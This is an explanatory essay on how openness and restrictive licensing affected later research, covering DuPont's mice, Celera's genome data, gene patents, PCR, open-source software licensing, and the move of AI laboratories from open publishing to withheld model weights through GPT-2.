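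Now *ψ* both reduces what the first inventor gets from each successful continuation and makes a continuation more likely. Suppose *V* = 200, *p* = 0.3 and *w* = 1, and that with *ψ* = 0 there is a 40 percent chance that someone continues a discovery. The first stage is worth 0.3 × 0.4 × 59 − 1 = 6.08. If the inventor gives up 10 and the chance rises to 60 percent, the first stage is worth 0.3 × 0.6 × 49 − 1 = 7.82, so the inventor gains. If the chance rises only to 45 percent, the value falls to about 5.6. The inventor breaks even at a little over 48 percent.

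In general, a small increase in openness helps the first inventor when *A*′(*ψ*)/*A*(*ψ*) is greater than 1/(*pV* − *ψ* − *w*). The left side is the proportional rise in the chance of finding a successor, and the right side is the proportional loss on each success. (The condition in the 2009 draft omits the wage, because Murray and colleagues, in multiplying out the formula, went on paying the second researcher even when nobody had turned up.)

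Nobody has measured *A*(*ψ*) for mice. DuPont could have dropped its terms at any time but kept them for years, which suggests that it did not expect to gain by opening up. DuPont may have misjudged its own interest, but it is at least as likely that most of the benefit of new research went to people DuPont could never have collected from. In that case, openness was good for science but still a loss for DuPont.

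The same draft makes a further argument that applies only to universities. An academic who is free to choose will sometimes lose interest in her own project, and if she can see and use other people's materials, she may move to one of their projects. Murray and colleagues called the chance of this move *φ*, so the probability that a free scientist does useful work at some stage rises from *α* to *α* + (1 − *α*)*φ*. In the earlier worked example, a *φ* of 0.4 would raise the value of the university's first stage from 6.35 to 9.29. The firm's 3.7 would not change, because its owner never lets scientists switch projects. On this argument, openness is worth most where researchers choose their own work, which is why Murray and colleagues expected the NIH agreements to bring in new people and new subjects as well as more papers.

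### Research with the mice after 1998

Biologists who use a particular research mouse customarily cite the article that first described it, so Murray and colleagues could trace the use of each mouse through citations. They studied 2,171 mice whose makers had described them in print between 1987 and 1998. The agreements affected the DuPont group, which contained 28 Cre-lox and 102 Onco mice. The comparison group contained 1,895 knock-out and 146 spontaneous mice, whose availability did not change.

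The method was difference-in-differences, as in Murray and Stern's study of papers whose findings were also patented, but here the patents stayed in force and the owner relaxed the terms. Knock-out mice make a good comparison because they were also patented general-purpose tools, but their makers' university never enforced the patent.

Citations to the DuPont mice rose by 30 percent relative to the others, excluding the year of each agreement and the following year to allow for publishing delays. The rise was 22 percent in the next three years and 43 percent after that. Citations in the fifty most prestigious journals rose by 41 percent, so editors did not judge the additional work to be of low quality.

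New users accounted for most of the increase. The number of papers whose last author, usually the head of the laboratory, had never cited that mouse before rose by 38 percent. The number by previous users rose by 13 percent, which was not statistically significant. These figures come from the 2009 draft. The journal version appeared in February 2016, and Aghion (2016), in *Économie de la science*, gave the same figures in a lecture that November.

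The subjects of research changed too. Murray and colleagues looked at the keywords that a citation database, rather than the papers' authors, assigned to each paper. After the agreements, keywords new to a given mouse became 26 percent more frequent, while familiar keywords became slightly but not significantly less frequent. Murray and colleagues emphasize this finding in their published abstract because a count of papers alone would have missed it. A restrictive license mostly kept away people who wanted to try something unusual and could not tell in advance whether it would be worth the paperwork.

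After the first agreement, citations to Cre-lox mice rose by 47 percent, with the increase in journals of basic research. After the second, citations to Onco mice rose by 27 percent, in applied journals. Before 1998 scientists often could not get Cre-lox mice at all, so the first agreement mainly opened up access. Onco mice had been available from the Jackson Laboratory since 1992, but scientists who used them to develop something commercial risked a claim from DuPont. The second agreement removed that risk. In the terms of the model, the main obstacle had been *A* for Cre-lox and DuPont's claim on later rewards for Onco.

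This evidence fits the theory neatly, but it rests on 28 Cre-lox papers and a rough sorting of journals into basic and applied. The evidence for the overall increase is stronger. In his lecture, Aghion checked whether the DuPont mice had already been gaining on the others, and found that the difference in trend before the agreements was 0.3 percent a year, statistically indistinguishable from zero. When the estimate allows for separate trends, the immediate jump shrinks to about 15 percent, and growth then speeds up by about 5 percent a year. A gradual rise is to be expected, since new research lines take time to develop.

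The total gain to science is harder to estimate, because some of the new users must have put aside other work. The DuPont mice in the sample received very roughly 1,600 citations a year between them, so a 30 percent rise is about 500 papers, while the knock-out mice received some 40,000 citations a year. Even if all 500 papers had come at the expense of research on knock-out mice, the comparison group would have shrunk by little more than 1 percent. This shift would therefore barely affect the estimate for the DuPont mice, but that estimate could overstate the gain to biology as a whole. The new keywords are some evidence that the agreements did more than draw researchers away from other work.

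The journal version also reports that researchers did not create fewer new mice after the agreements, which is some evidence, though not strong, against the worry about discouraging toolmakers. Most people who make research mice are academics, who earn a salary and want credit, and easier access to the Cre-lox method made their job simpler. The worry was about companies like DuPont that might pay for the next method, and the number of new mice doesn't show whether those companies developed fewer methods.

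The agreement seems to have changed little for DuPont's commercial customers. In *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation*, Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues (2010) examined patents that mention Cre-lox mice and saw no visible effect of the agreement on company patenting. They expected none, since the agreement was not meant for companies. Opening a research tool to academics need not destroy the market for it, provided the owner can tell academic users from commercial ones.

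### Celera's two years of restricted genes

The papers on the mice were always public, and the dispute was about the animals. In the race to sequence the human genome, the findings themselves were for sale.

The public Human Genome Project began in 1990 and planned to finish in 2005. In 1996 the heads of its largest laboratories met in Bermuda and agreed to post new DNA sequences on an open website within 24 hours, instead of the six months allowed under the earlier American policy. In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter helped found a company, later named Celera, to sequence the whole genome in three years at much lower cost. According to *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of the data-sharing rules, a maker of sequencing machines backed the venture. Venter intended to release data every three months. When the public project objected, he answered that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than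 it is to never," as quoted in *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*.

Celera and the public project both published draft genomes in February 2001. Celera's paper appeared in *Science*, but the company restricted the use of its data by contract. Anyone could view the sequence on its website or order a free DVD, after promising not to redistribute the data or use it commercially. Academics could use it in noncommercial research and publish their findings. Larger institutions paid for fuller access. Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, cites reported prices of $5 million to $15 million a year for drug companies and $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory for universities. Anyone who wanted to sell a product based on the data had to negotiate a license.

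Customers paid Celera for a head start of at most two years, although everyone knew that the public project would sequence the same genes by 2003 and post them for free. Venter said the drug companies that had signed up "didn't want to wait for it."

Heidi Williams, an economist, studied later research on the 1,682 genes that only Celera had sequenced in 2001, about 6 percent of all known genes. By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. Laboratories offered a diagnostic test based on about 3 percent of the Celera genes and 5.4 percent of the others.

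Those gaps exaggerate the effect, because the public project had deliberately started with genes of known medical importance, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, which left Celera with less promising ones. To check this, Williams counted the papers published on each gene before 2001 and found fewer on the Celera genes. Once she adjusted for the earlier papers, the shortfall in later research and testing was about 20 to 30 percent.

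Williams also followed the same genes over time, which controls for any fixed differences in how promising they were. The number of papers published on a gene each year rose in the first year after the public project had sequenced it, and stayed higher. She did not find the burst of papers and later fall that would have occurred if scientists had finished their work and were waiting for the restrictions to lapse.

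Williams's cleanest comparison uses only Celera's genes. The public project re-sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier papers on a gene did not predict which year it was re-sequenced. Genes released in 2003 soon attracted as many new papers a year as those released in 2002. But scientists knew less about the functions of the 2003 genes, and still did in 2008. She could not rule out that each additional year under Celera's terms meant a full year of lost research that nobody later made up.

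The fall in papers is a little surprising, because academics were free to use Celera's data and publish. But the contract stopped them from passing sequences on, and a scientist who hoped that her work might lead to a product had to expect to negotiate with Celera afterward. A company that negotiates before it starts work can walk away, so it will get a reasonable deal, but once it has spent the money, the owner of the data can demand most of the profit. Celera seems usually to have negotiated after the money was spent. It had also applied for patents on many genes, and researchers could not know that most of these applications would fail.

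When the public project re-sequenced a gene, the restrictions on it ended and it appeared in the free databases that biologists search every day. Because both happened at once, Williams's data cannot separate the two, and part of the effect may have nothing to do with legal terms. This makes it harder to judge how much the contract was to blame, though it hardly matters to anyone deciding how to release data.

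Celera may still have done more good than harm. The public project brought its finishing date forward to 2003 after Celera appeared, and many observers attribute the earlier date to the competition. Williams left open whether Celera's overall effect was good, and concluded only that paying it a lump sum to release its data might have been better than letting it restrict them.

### Why gene patents had less effect

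Celera protected its gene data by contract, although the Celera study is often taken as evidence about gene patents. Williams later studied the patents with Bhaven Sampat. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), they matched the gene sequences in successful and unsuccessful American patent applications to later research and products. They found that patented genes were already more valuable before they were patented, so comparing them with all other genes would be misleading.

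To deal with this, they first compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in rejected ones, since somebody had thought each of them worth claiming. They also used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others, which makes an application's success partly a matter of luck. With both methods, they found that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on later research or product development.

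Both this and the Celera result can be true, because a patent and a contract restrict different things. A patent application has to disclose the gene's sequence, and the public project posted nearly all sequences. A biologist could therefore study a patented gene without asking the patent's owner, or even knowing about the patent, and owners seldom sued academics. Celera was the only source of its sequences for up to two years, and researchers had to accept its terms before they could see the data.

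The comparison between granted and refused applications could also miss harm done by the application itself. If scientists avoided a gene because someone had applied for a patent on it, research would be equally low whether or not the application later succeeded, and the comparison would show no effect. So Sampat and Williams have good evidence that a granted patent did little harm beyond what the application had done, but much less evidence about the harm of the application.

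An average can also hide serious harm in a few cases, especially where the owner enforces the patent. *Continental drift?*, a study of European testing laboratories, cites a 2001 survey in which 53 percent of the American laboratories surveyed had decided against developing or offering a genetic test because of a patent. Patent owners were most likely to enforce their patents against testing laboratories, since a laboratory that sells tests is a visible competitor. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down patents on isolated human DNA in a case against Myriad Genetics, which had enforced its patents on two genes linked to breast cancer.

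While the patent study was still under way, the law blog Written Description (2015) reported that Williams had warned against drawing broad lessons about patent policy from the Celera study. The practical lesson is that it matters who controls the supply. Researchers had to get DuPont's mice and Celera's sequences from a supplier, and restrictions on supply reduced research in both cases. By contrast, researchers could get the sequence of a patented gene for free.

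### Many owners, or one unhelpful colleague

DuPont was a single owner with unpopular terms. The anticommons argument instead concerns projects that need permission from many owners. It comes from "Can Patents Deter Innovation?" (1998) by the law professors Michael Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg. The name contrasts with the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared pasture because nobody can keep anyone out.

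The more owners a project needs licenses from, the less likely it is to go ahead. If each negotiation has an independent 90 percent chance of success, a project that needs one license will probably go ahead, but one that needs ten has only about a 35 percent chance (0.9 to the tenth power) of getting them all. Prices also add up, since ten owners who each ask for 3 percent of sales are together asking for 30 percent. Heller and Eisenberg thought reach-through licenses made this worse, because each toolmaker acquires a claim on a product that does not exist yet. DuPont's mice were among their examples. They granted that such licenses let a poor laboratory start work without paying.

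Owners of patents on research tools have a reason to reach a deal, because nobody makes money from a blocked project. Heller and Eisenberg argued that deals can still fail because negotiations take time, universities and companies want different things, and people overvalue what they own. Murray and Stern found that citations fell most for patents with many predecessors, which is some evidence that these obstacles stop research.

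In "View from the Bench" (2005), John Walsh, Charlene Cho and Wesley Cohen surveyed about 400 biomedical researchers at universities, government laboratories and nonprofits. Someone else's patent had delayed only about 1 percent of them, and none had abandoned a project because of one. One reason is that only about 5 percent regularly checked for patents. Getting materials was a much bigger obstacle. Other scientists or companies had refused roughly one in five of the most recent requests, and slow responses also held up projects.

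Scientists refused requests mainly when the person asking was a competitor, when the material took a lot of work to prepare, or when they themselves had commercial interests. Whether the material was patented made little difference. Much of the secrecy therefore came from inside open science, where the race to publish first gives scientists a reason to withhold a mouse or cell line that would help a rival.

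The survey has two limits as evidence about the mice. It took place after the NIH agreements, when the worst dispute over a research tool was over. It also covered only projects that people had, while the Cre-lox evidence suggests that the main loss was in projects that outsiders never thought of starting. A scientist who worked on something else in 1995 because Cre-lox mice were too much trouble would not have reported an abandoned project. Still, the survey and the mouse study both indicate that scientists can work around a patent much more easily than they can do without the material.

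Some companies that owned essential research tools did not ask scientists how they used them. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA millions of times, is probably the most widely used technique in molecular biology. Kary Mullis devised it in 1983 at the biotechnology company Cetus, which published the method, patented it and sold the rights to the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche in 1991 for $300 million. Most academic laboratories never negotiated a PCR license, because the price of the enzyme and the machine from an authorized supplier included permission to use the method for research. Commercial testing laboratories paid royalties separately.

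The owner of PCR thus earned more from laboratories that used it more, without requiring annual reports or making claims on their discoveries. The price of the enzyme drew complaints, and Roche spent years in court with a rival supplier. But a price is a much smaller barrier to research than an open-ended claim on the results, and a scientist with an odd idea could try it for the cost of the chemicals. Companies that charge for AI models by the amount of use have a similar business. However, their customers send requests to the company's computers, while a biologist ran PCR on her own bench and could inspect, alter and publish every step.

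## Software companies and free source code, from the 1990s to 2025

Programmers write source code, which a computer translates into the zeros and ones it can run. Customers can use a program with only the translated version, but anyone who wants to learn how it works or change it needs the source code. A software company can therefore sell a program and keep its source code secret. If the company publishes the code under an open-source license, which lets anyone read, change and share it, it also gives away the program it had been selling, as an AI company does when it releases a model's weights.

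### Unix and its Berkeley version

Programmers at AT&T's Bell Laboratories wrote the operating system Unix around 1970, and AT&T let universities have it, with its source code, for little or nothing. AT&T, then the American telephone monopoly, did so partly because it had settled an antitrust case in 1956 by agreeing to stay out of other businesses. An article from USENIX (2018), an association of Unix users, describes Unix as "freely shared as a result of AT&T legal requirements."

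The University of California, Berkeley, received a copy of Unix in January 1974, and its students began to improve it. McKusick, one of the programmers, tells the story in *Twenty Years of Berkeley Unix* (1999). From 1977 Berkeley sent out its additions, always with the full source code, and recipients fixed errors and wrote new features. By the 1980s AT&T was selling Unix commercially, and anyone who wanted Berkeley's version also had to buy an increasingly expensive AT&T license.

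Keith Bostic, a Berkeley programmer, set out to remove AT&T's code. He asked volunteers on the internet to rewrite the Unix utilities using only their published descriptions, and offered to list them as contributors. Within 18 months they had rewritten nearly all the important ones. Bostic, McKusick and a colleague then went through the core of the system file by file and deleted everything that came from AT&T except six files they could not easily replace. Berkeley released the rest in June 1991, and an outside programmer supplied the missing six files within six months.

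A company named BSDI began selling the completed system for $995 in January 1992 and advertised it as 99 percent cheaper than AT&T's. AT&T's Unix subsidiary sued BSDI and then the university, which countersued because AT&T had used Berkeley's code without giving credit. Under the settlement of January 1994, Berkeley removed three of the release's 18,000 files and made small changes to others. It also added AT&T's copyright notice to about 70 files, which could still be distributed freely.

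AT&T's copyright covered the text of its programs but not the ideas in them, so programmers could write a replacement from a description. DuPont's mice were better protected, because biologists could not easily make one from a description.

### Who profits when copying is easy

The economist David Teece's *Profiting From Technological Innovation* (1986) tries to explain why innovators often earn less from their inventions than imitators and suppliers do. The main example in a revised version, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, is the CAT scanner, which combines many X-rays into a picture of a slice of the body. The British company EMI invented it and brought it to the United States in 1973. EMI lost the lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth, although its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention.

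Teece's explanation combines appropriability with complementary assets. Competitors could take a scanner apart and copy its essential features, so appropriability was low. Hospitals also needed training and repairs for such a complicated machine, and EMI could not provide enough of either. General Electric already had the service network, the sales force and the reputation, so it took most of the market once it had a scanner of its own.

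The kind of complementary asset matters too. A company that designs a running shoe can choose from many factories, so the factories have little power over it. But if an innovation needs an asset that only a few firms have, the asset's owner can demand a large share of the profit. Teece thought that such an owner could conceivably take all of it if the innovation were also easy to copy. He advised innovators in that position to buy or build the scarce asset before their imitators did, though he recognized that many would lack the time or money.

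Teece's argument also explains how a company can profit from code it gives away if it controls a complementary asset. By the same argument, giving code away does not necessarily create competition. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj apply Teece to AI in *Old Moats for New Models* and use synthetic insulin as an example. Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate that market more than two decades after their formulation patents expired, because they have the brands and the distribution.

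### Why programmers and companies give code away

The volunteers who rewrote Unix for Berkeley received only a credit. Lerner and Tirole (2002), in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, asked why skilled programmers would work on those terms. Some rewards are immediate. A programmer who fixes an error may need the repaired program for her own job, and an interesting project can be more fun than the work her employer assigns. Job offers, access to investors and the respect of other programmers come later. Lerner and Tirole grouped these later rewards as the signaling incentive, because the programmer earns them by showing how good she is.

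Signaling talent works better when outsiders can see the performance, effort affects the result, and the result is a good indicator of talent. Open-source code does well on all three, since anyone can see who wrote each part, how hard the problem was and whether the solution was clever. This resembles the priority rule in science, which also rewards people with reputation for work that others can inspect. Programmers regard removing someone's name from a project as a serious offense.

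The signaling argument also predicts that volunteers will neglect documentation and easy menus, which few other programmers notice, in favor of work they admire, such as a good operating system. Lerner and Tirole found open-source programs weakest in documentation and ease of use. They also cite a study of 25 million lines of code in which the most active tenth of the nearly 13,000 contributors wrote 72 percent of the code, while more than three-quarters contributed only once.

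By Lerner and Tirole's test, a company gains from releasing code if the release adds more profit on another product than the company loses on the code. Suppose a company makes a yearly profit of $5 million from a web browser and $40 million from software that runs websites. Giving the browser away is profitable if it raises profit on the website software by more than an eighth. If a rival has already cut browser profits to $1 million, an increase of just over 2.5 percent is enough. Companies that have fallen behind therefore have the strongest reason to publish their code.

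Netscape released its browser's source code in 1998, when it was losing to Microsoft's free Internet Explorer. The release went badly at first, with only about two dozen postings from outside developers in the first year. Netscape's programmers had written the browser in such a way that nobody could change one part without understanding the others. Netscape also had to drop proposed license terms that would have let it put volunteers' work into a closed product.

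Joel Spolsky, a former Microsoft manager, described the general strategy in *Strategy Letter V*, a 2002 post on his blog, Joel on Software. A complement is something that people buy along with a product, as they buy gasoline with cars. When the complement gets cheaper, more people want the product, so a company gains by making its complements as cheap as possible. Microsoft licensed its operating system to any computer maker that wanted it. The makers competed until computers were cheap and barely profitable, and every computer needed Microsoft's software. According to *Laws of Tech*, an essay on the same strategy, the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian had already discussed the idea extensively in their 1999 book *Information Rules*.

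Spolsky used this to explain why large companies paid programmers to write free code. IBM was turning into a consulting business, and its clients had more to spend on consultants if the software cost nothing. Meta and Nvidia, which earn their money from advertising and chips, have similar reasons to release model weights. But a company can also undercut its own product. Sun Microsystems sold computers, so it made sense for it to support free software. It also promoted the Java language, which let programs run on anybody's computer, and Spolsky doubted that Sun would have anything left to charge for.

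Decisions to release source code may involve less planning than they appear to. Spolsky admitted that Netscape's managers may simply have gone along with what their programmers wanted. Lerner and Tirole pointed out that when a company pays for free code, every other company that uses it benefits too, so each will tend to pay too little unless they organize a joint effort.

### Android's free code and controlled services

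Google's Android, a phone operating system, is the largest example of the strategy. Google published the source code in 2008, and any manufacturer could use and change it without paying. Phones became cheaper and more people used them to search the web, which benefited Google because it makes most of its money from search.

Free code alone would not have guaranteed that those searches went to Google. A manufacturer could have taken Android and installed a different search engine. Google prevented this by keeping control of the Play Store, the app store that buyers expected on an Android phone. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Google Android* (2026), described the terms:

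- To license the Play Store, a manufacturer had to install Google Search and the Chrome browser on its devices.
- To get the licenses for Google Search and the Play Store, it had to promise not to sell any device running a version of Android that Google had not approved.
- Some manufacturers and phone networks received a share of Google's advertising revenue if they did not install a rival search service on an agreed range of devices.

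The open license gave manufacturers the right to change Android's code, but Google's contract took away most of that right's value, mainly through the promise about unapproved versions. Amazon made its own version of Android for its tablets, but a manufacturer that had signed Google's terms could not sell even one phone model running it without breaking the agreement.

The European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion for these practices (*Antitrust*, 2018). In 2022 a lower court rejected part of the case about revenue sharing and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion, which the Court of Justice upheld in July 2026. The courts rejected Google's argument that it had legitimate reasons for banning unapproved versions, and found that the ban tended to shut incompatible versions out of the market.

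Android's source code is still public, so programmers can study it, and Google has earned a great deal from Android. But most manufacturers could use the code commercially only on Google's terms. Google could set those terms because manufacturers needed its app store, whose source code it never published.

### Open core and the cloud

Many small companies that wrote one popular program, and had no other business to fund it, adopted a model known as open core, in which the basic program is free and the company sells additions to it. Sendmail, Inc. was an early example. Its founder, Eric Allman, had written the free program that handled about three-quarters of the internet's email in 2000. The company paid two engineers to work almost full time on the free version and tried to sell easier interfaces and services. Later companies sold security features, backup tools or technical support for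 free databases.

Open core relies on customers running the free program on their own computers and needing help with it. Cloud providers, which rent out computing over the internet, removed that need. In 2015 Amazon began to offer Elasticsearch, a program for searching large collections of text, as a ready-to-use service. Customers paid Amazon by the hour and no longer had to install or maintain anything. The program's open license did not entitle Elastic, the company that had written most of it, to any money from these sales. In 2019 Amazon also released free replacements for several of the features that Elastic charged for.

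Older licenses were not written with cloud services in mind. The GNU General Public License, the best known of the strict ones, requires people who distribute a changed program to publish their changes, but a cloud provider runs the program on its own computers and sends customers the results, without distributing the program itself. A later version, the Affero license, requires anyone who runs a changed program as a service to publish the changes. But it does not cover the surrounding software that makes the service convenient, which was much of what customers were paying Amazon for.

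This is an example of Teece's argument in which the innovator loses. The code was free to copy, and a few very large companies owned the data centers, customer accounts and billing systems. Lerner and Tirole had worried in 2002 that a commercial participant might "hijack" an open project by building a closed product on top of it, and admitted that economists knew little about which license would best prevent this.

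Engineers at the cloud companies also improved some of the programs. Engineers from Amazon and Alibaba helped run the Redis project, which develops a program that keeps data in a computer's memory so that websites can fetch it quickly.

### Four companies change their licenses

From 2018 several open-core companies replaced their open licenses with more restrictive ones.

| Company and program | Old license | New license | Response | Return to an open license |
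|---|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB, a database | Affero | Server Side Public License, October 2018 | Amazon wrote a compatible database, DocumentDB | None |
| Elastic, Elasticsearch | Apache | Server Side or Elastic's own license, January 2021 | Amazon copied the last open version as OpenSearch | Affero added as an option, August 2024 |
| HashiCorp, Terraform, which sets up cloud servers | Mozilla | Business Source License, August 2023 | Competitors and users copied it as OpenTofu | None |
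| Redis | BSD | Server Side or Redis's own license, March 2024 | Cloud and other companies copied it as Valkey | Affero added as an option, May 2025 |

Under MongoDB's new license, anyone who offers the database as a service must publish the source code of everything used to run the service, including the software for backups and monitoring. This condition doesn't affect customers who only use the database, but large cloud providers are unlikely to accept it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, does not recognize the license as open source. Three months after the license change, Amazon introduced DocumentDB, which accepts the same commands as MongoDB but runs on Amazon's own code. Berkeley's volunteers had shown thirty years earlier that programmers can build a substitute for a program from its published behavior alone.

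HashiCorp's license lets people use the code for anything except competing with HashiCorp's paid products, and each version becomes open after four years. The company complained less about the giant cloud providers than about smaller companies that sold services based on Terraform. Several of those smaller companies promised engineers to work on a copy of Terraform. Within six weeks of the license change, the copy had moved to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects.

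A license change applies only to new versions of a program, so the community can still copy an old version and develop it separately. Programmers call this copy a fork, and it starts as a complete, working program. The Linux Foundation announced Valkey, a fork of Redis, eight days after Redis changed its license. Amazon, Google and Oracle supported it, and some of the people who had run Redis went on to run Valkey. Several Linux distributions then replaced Redis with Valkey.

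Elastic and Redis only partly reversed their decisions. The Affero license they added is open source, but it is stricter than the licenses they had given up, and both companies kept the restrictive licenses as alternatives. Shay Banon, Elastic's founder, argued that the earlier move to restrictive licenses had worked, because Amazon had put its effort into its own version and customers no longer confused the two products. That is plausible for Elastic, though the move also created a permanent, well-funded competitor.

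It is hard to tell whether the new licenses brought in money. MongoDB had started its own cloud service in 2016, two years before its new license, so any later growth could have come from that service. There are also too few companies for the kind of difference-in-differences estimate that economists made for mice and patents. Companies tend to change their licenses when they are worried about sales, so comparing their growth before and after is likely to mislead.

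### How weights differ from source code

Open-source software shows that a company can publish its product and survive if it controls a complement. Two features of source code helped make this work, and model weights largely lack them.

Programmers can read source code and repair it line by line. Berkeley's programmers could settle a lawsuit by deleting three files because they knew which files AT&T's lawyers objected to and what each one did. What a model learned from a particular book is spread across billions of numbers, called weights, along with everything else it learned, and nobody can reliably remove it without training the model again. Weights resemble a compiled program, which a computer can run but people can hardly read. People who download the weights can adapt the model by training it further, which is much easier than altering a compiled program, but they can't see which part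 of the model was wrong. The closer equivalent of source code is the training data and recipe, which companies that release weights usually keep private.

Programmers can also improve source code in many small steps, each of which takes little more than someone's time. That works because a program has separate parts, and Lerner and Tirole doubted that the method would spread to industries where the work needs large teams and a lot of capital. Training a foundation model needs both. A thousand volunteers cannot split a training run among their laptops, and two groups that adapt the same weights cannot simply combine their improvements the way programmers combine changes to a program. *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, an assessment of open weights by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, noted that developers of open-weight models also generally do not see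 how people use them, whereas companies that sell access can learn from their customers' requests.

Users of open weights have less protection than users of open-source software, whose main protection is the ability to fork the code. When Redis changed its license, the companies that depended on it could keep developing the last open version, and the threat of such a fork limits how much any software company can restrict its users. Users of open weights also keep the version they have downloaded. But if the maker stops releasing new ones, they can adapt the old model only so far, and a successor would need a large new training run. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj likewise argued that Meta would still control how its models were trained in future, even if it published the weights, because it owned the computers.

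## How AI papers and AI weights came apart, 2012 to 2023

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network in ImageNet, an annual contest in recognizing objects in photographs. Given five guesses per photograph, their network missed the right answer 15.3 percent of the time, and the runner-up missed it 26.2 percent of the time. The three published their method, and in March 2013 Google bought the small company they had formed. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and others then built large AI laboratories, which published at the same conferences as universities. In March 2023 OpenAI, which Sutskever had helped to found, released GPT-4 with a report that left out almost everything about how the company had trained it.

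### Why companies published

Nelson and Arrow had explained why a company should be reluctant to pay for research that its competitors can read. Rosenberg (1990), in *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, asked why some companies did a good deal of it anyway. He thought research often led to something the company could sell, and that even when it did not, a company with its own scientists could make better use of what universities discovered.

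AI companies learned from universities. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, relies on attention, a technique Google's researchers took from a 2014 paper on translation by three academics. Google could have read that paper without publishing anything itself, but it needed people who could understand such papers, and most of them were academics who wanted to keep publishing. When Facebook hired Yann LeCun of New York University to run its AI laboratory in 2013, he kept his professorship. Apple, which had a reputation for secrecy and by many accounts struggled to recruit for AI, announced in December 2016 that its AI researchers could publish.

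Publishing also did little harm to these companies' business, because they did not sell models. In 2017 Google's parent company, Alphabet, got about 86 percent of its revenue from advertising. A competitor could read how Google's translation software worked but would still lack Google's search engine, users and advertisers.

Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020), in *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, studied 3,807 American manufacturers between 1980 and 2015, counting each company's scientific papers and checking whose patents cited them. Companies published more when their own patents drew on their science and less when rivals' patents did. In the model behind the study, research makes it cheaper for a company to develop products, but it can do the same for a rival. For example, a project that costs $10 million, saves the company $16 million in development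 and lets a rival take $3 million of its profit would be worth $3 million to the company. If the rival could take $9 million, the company would lose $3 million.

Arora and colleagues do not claim that these links are causal, and their sample of manufacturers excludes Google. They also measure research by counting papers, so they cannot distinguish a company that stops doing research from one that stops publishing it. This matters in AI, where the companies that became more secretive were doing more research than ever.

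Corporate science was in decline when the AI laboratories appeared. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018), in *A theory of the US innovation ecosystem*, found that research fell from 28 percent of corporate research and development in 1985 to less than 20 percent in 2015. According to the American Economic Association, a company's own patents and its rivals' patents were equally likely to cite its research in 1990, but by 2015 rivals' patents were twice as likely to. The AI laboratories had more in common with Bell Laboratories, which was funded by AT&T's telephone monopoly. It employed 15,000 people in the late 1960s, about 1,200 of them with PhDs. Google's advertising business could likewise pay for research with no immediate product.

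### The Transformer paper and its patent

In June 2017 eight researchers, nearly all of them at Google, posted "Attention Is All You Need," which introduced the Transformer. Earlier language networks read a text one word at a time and often lost track of much earlier words. A Transformer takes in the whole passage at once and calculates, for each word, how much every other word should influence its meaning. The paper gave the size of each layer, the training schedule and the hardware, eight Nvidia processors running for three and a half days. Google also released the code, and with these details many laboratories repeated the work.

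Google had filed for a patent about three weeks before the paper appeared, so the Transformer is a patent-paper pair in Murray and Stern's sense. The Patent Office granted the patent in October 2019, 28 months after publication. By then OpenAI had built two generations of GPT language models on the design. There is no public record of Google suing anyone over the patent, and it never became a source of income like Stanford's gene-splicing license.

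Google still benefited from the Transformer for several years. In 2018 its researchers used the design to build BERT, a model for interpreting sentences, and in October 2019 Google began using BERT to interpret searches. Google used the research heavily, and letting rivals read it seemed to do the company little harm. That changed in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and Google's managers began to worry that people would ask a chatbot instead of a search engine.

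### OpenAI's promise and three releases

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, partly in reaction to laboratories that shared papers but answered to commercial interests. Its founding statement said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents (Fortune, 2015). An early mission statement, from when OpenAI had 60 researchers and engineers, said it published at the leading conferences and released software tools. The list of things to publish did not include trained models, which hardly anybody was trying to sell in 2015.

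Some of OpenAI's founders did not expect its openness to last. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk, another founder, that it would make sense to become less open as the technology advanced, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science." He thought sharing everything was right in the short term because it would help with recruitment. OpenAI published the email in 2024, during a dispute with Musk. In its public charter of April 2018, OpenAI also said it expected to reduce its traditional publishing, but gave a different reason, safety and security concerns.

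| Model | What OpenAI released | What it withheld | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | A paper and a small version, then larger versions until November | The full model for nine months, the training code and the dataset | Malicious use |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | A detailed paper, then paid access from June | The weights | Revenue, the difficulty of running the model, control over misuse |
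| GPT-4, March 2023 | A report on test results and risks, and paid access | The weights, size, data and training method | Competition and safety |

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and the model could write several coherent paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full model "an experiment in responsible disclosure." The digital-rights group EFF thought the release strategy could have been much better and objected to hints of danger without supporting evidence. The company first released two smaller versions, which MIT Technology Review described as 8 percent and roughly a quarter of the full model's size. OpenAI released a half-size version in August and the full model in November.

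By August, OpenAI knew of five groups that had rebuilt the full model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Some of them had also chosen to release their versions in stages. Two recent master's graduates of Brown University made a copy with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built GROVER, a similar model, and withheld its larger versions while they studied how to detect machine-written text. OpenAI found no malicious use of the versions it had released. The staged release may have been useful practice, but it could not prevent access to GPT-2 for long, because the paper contained enough detail for competent readers to build their own.

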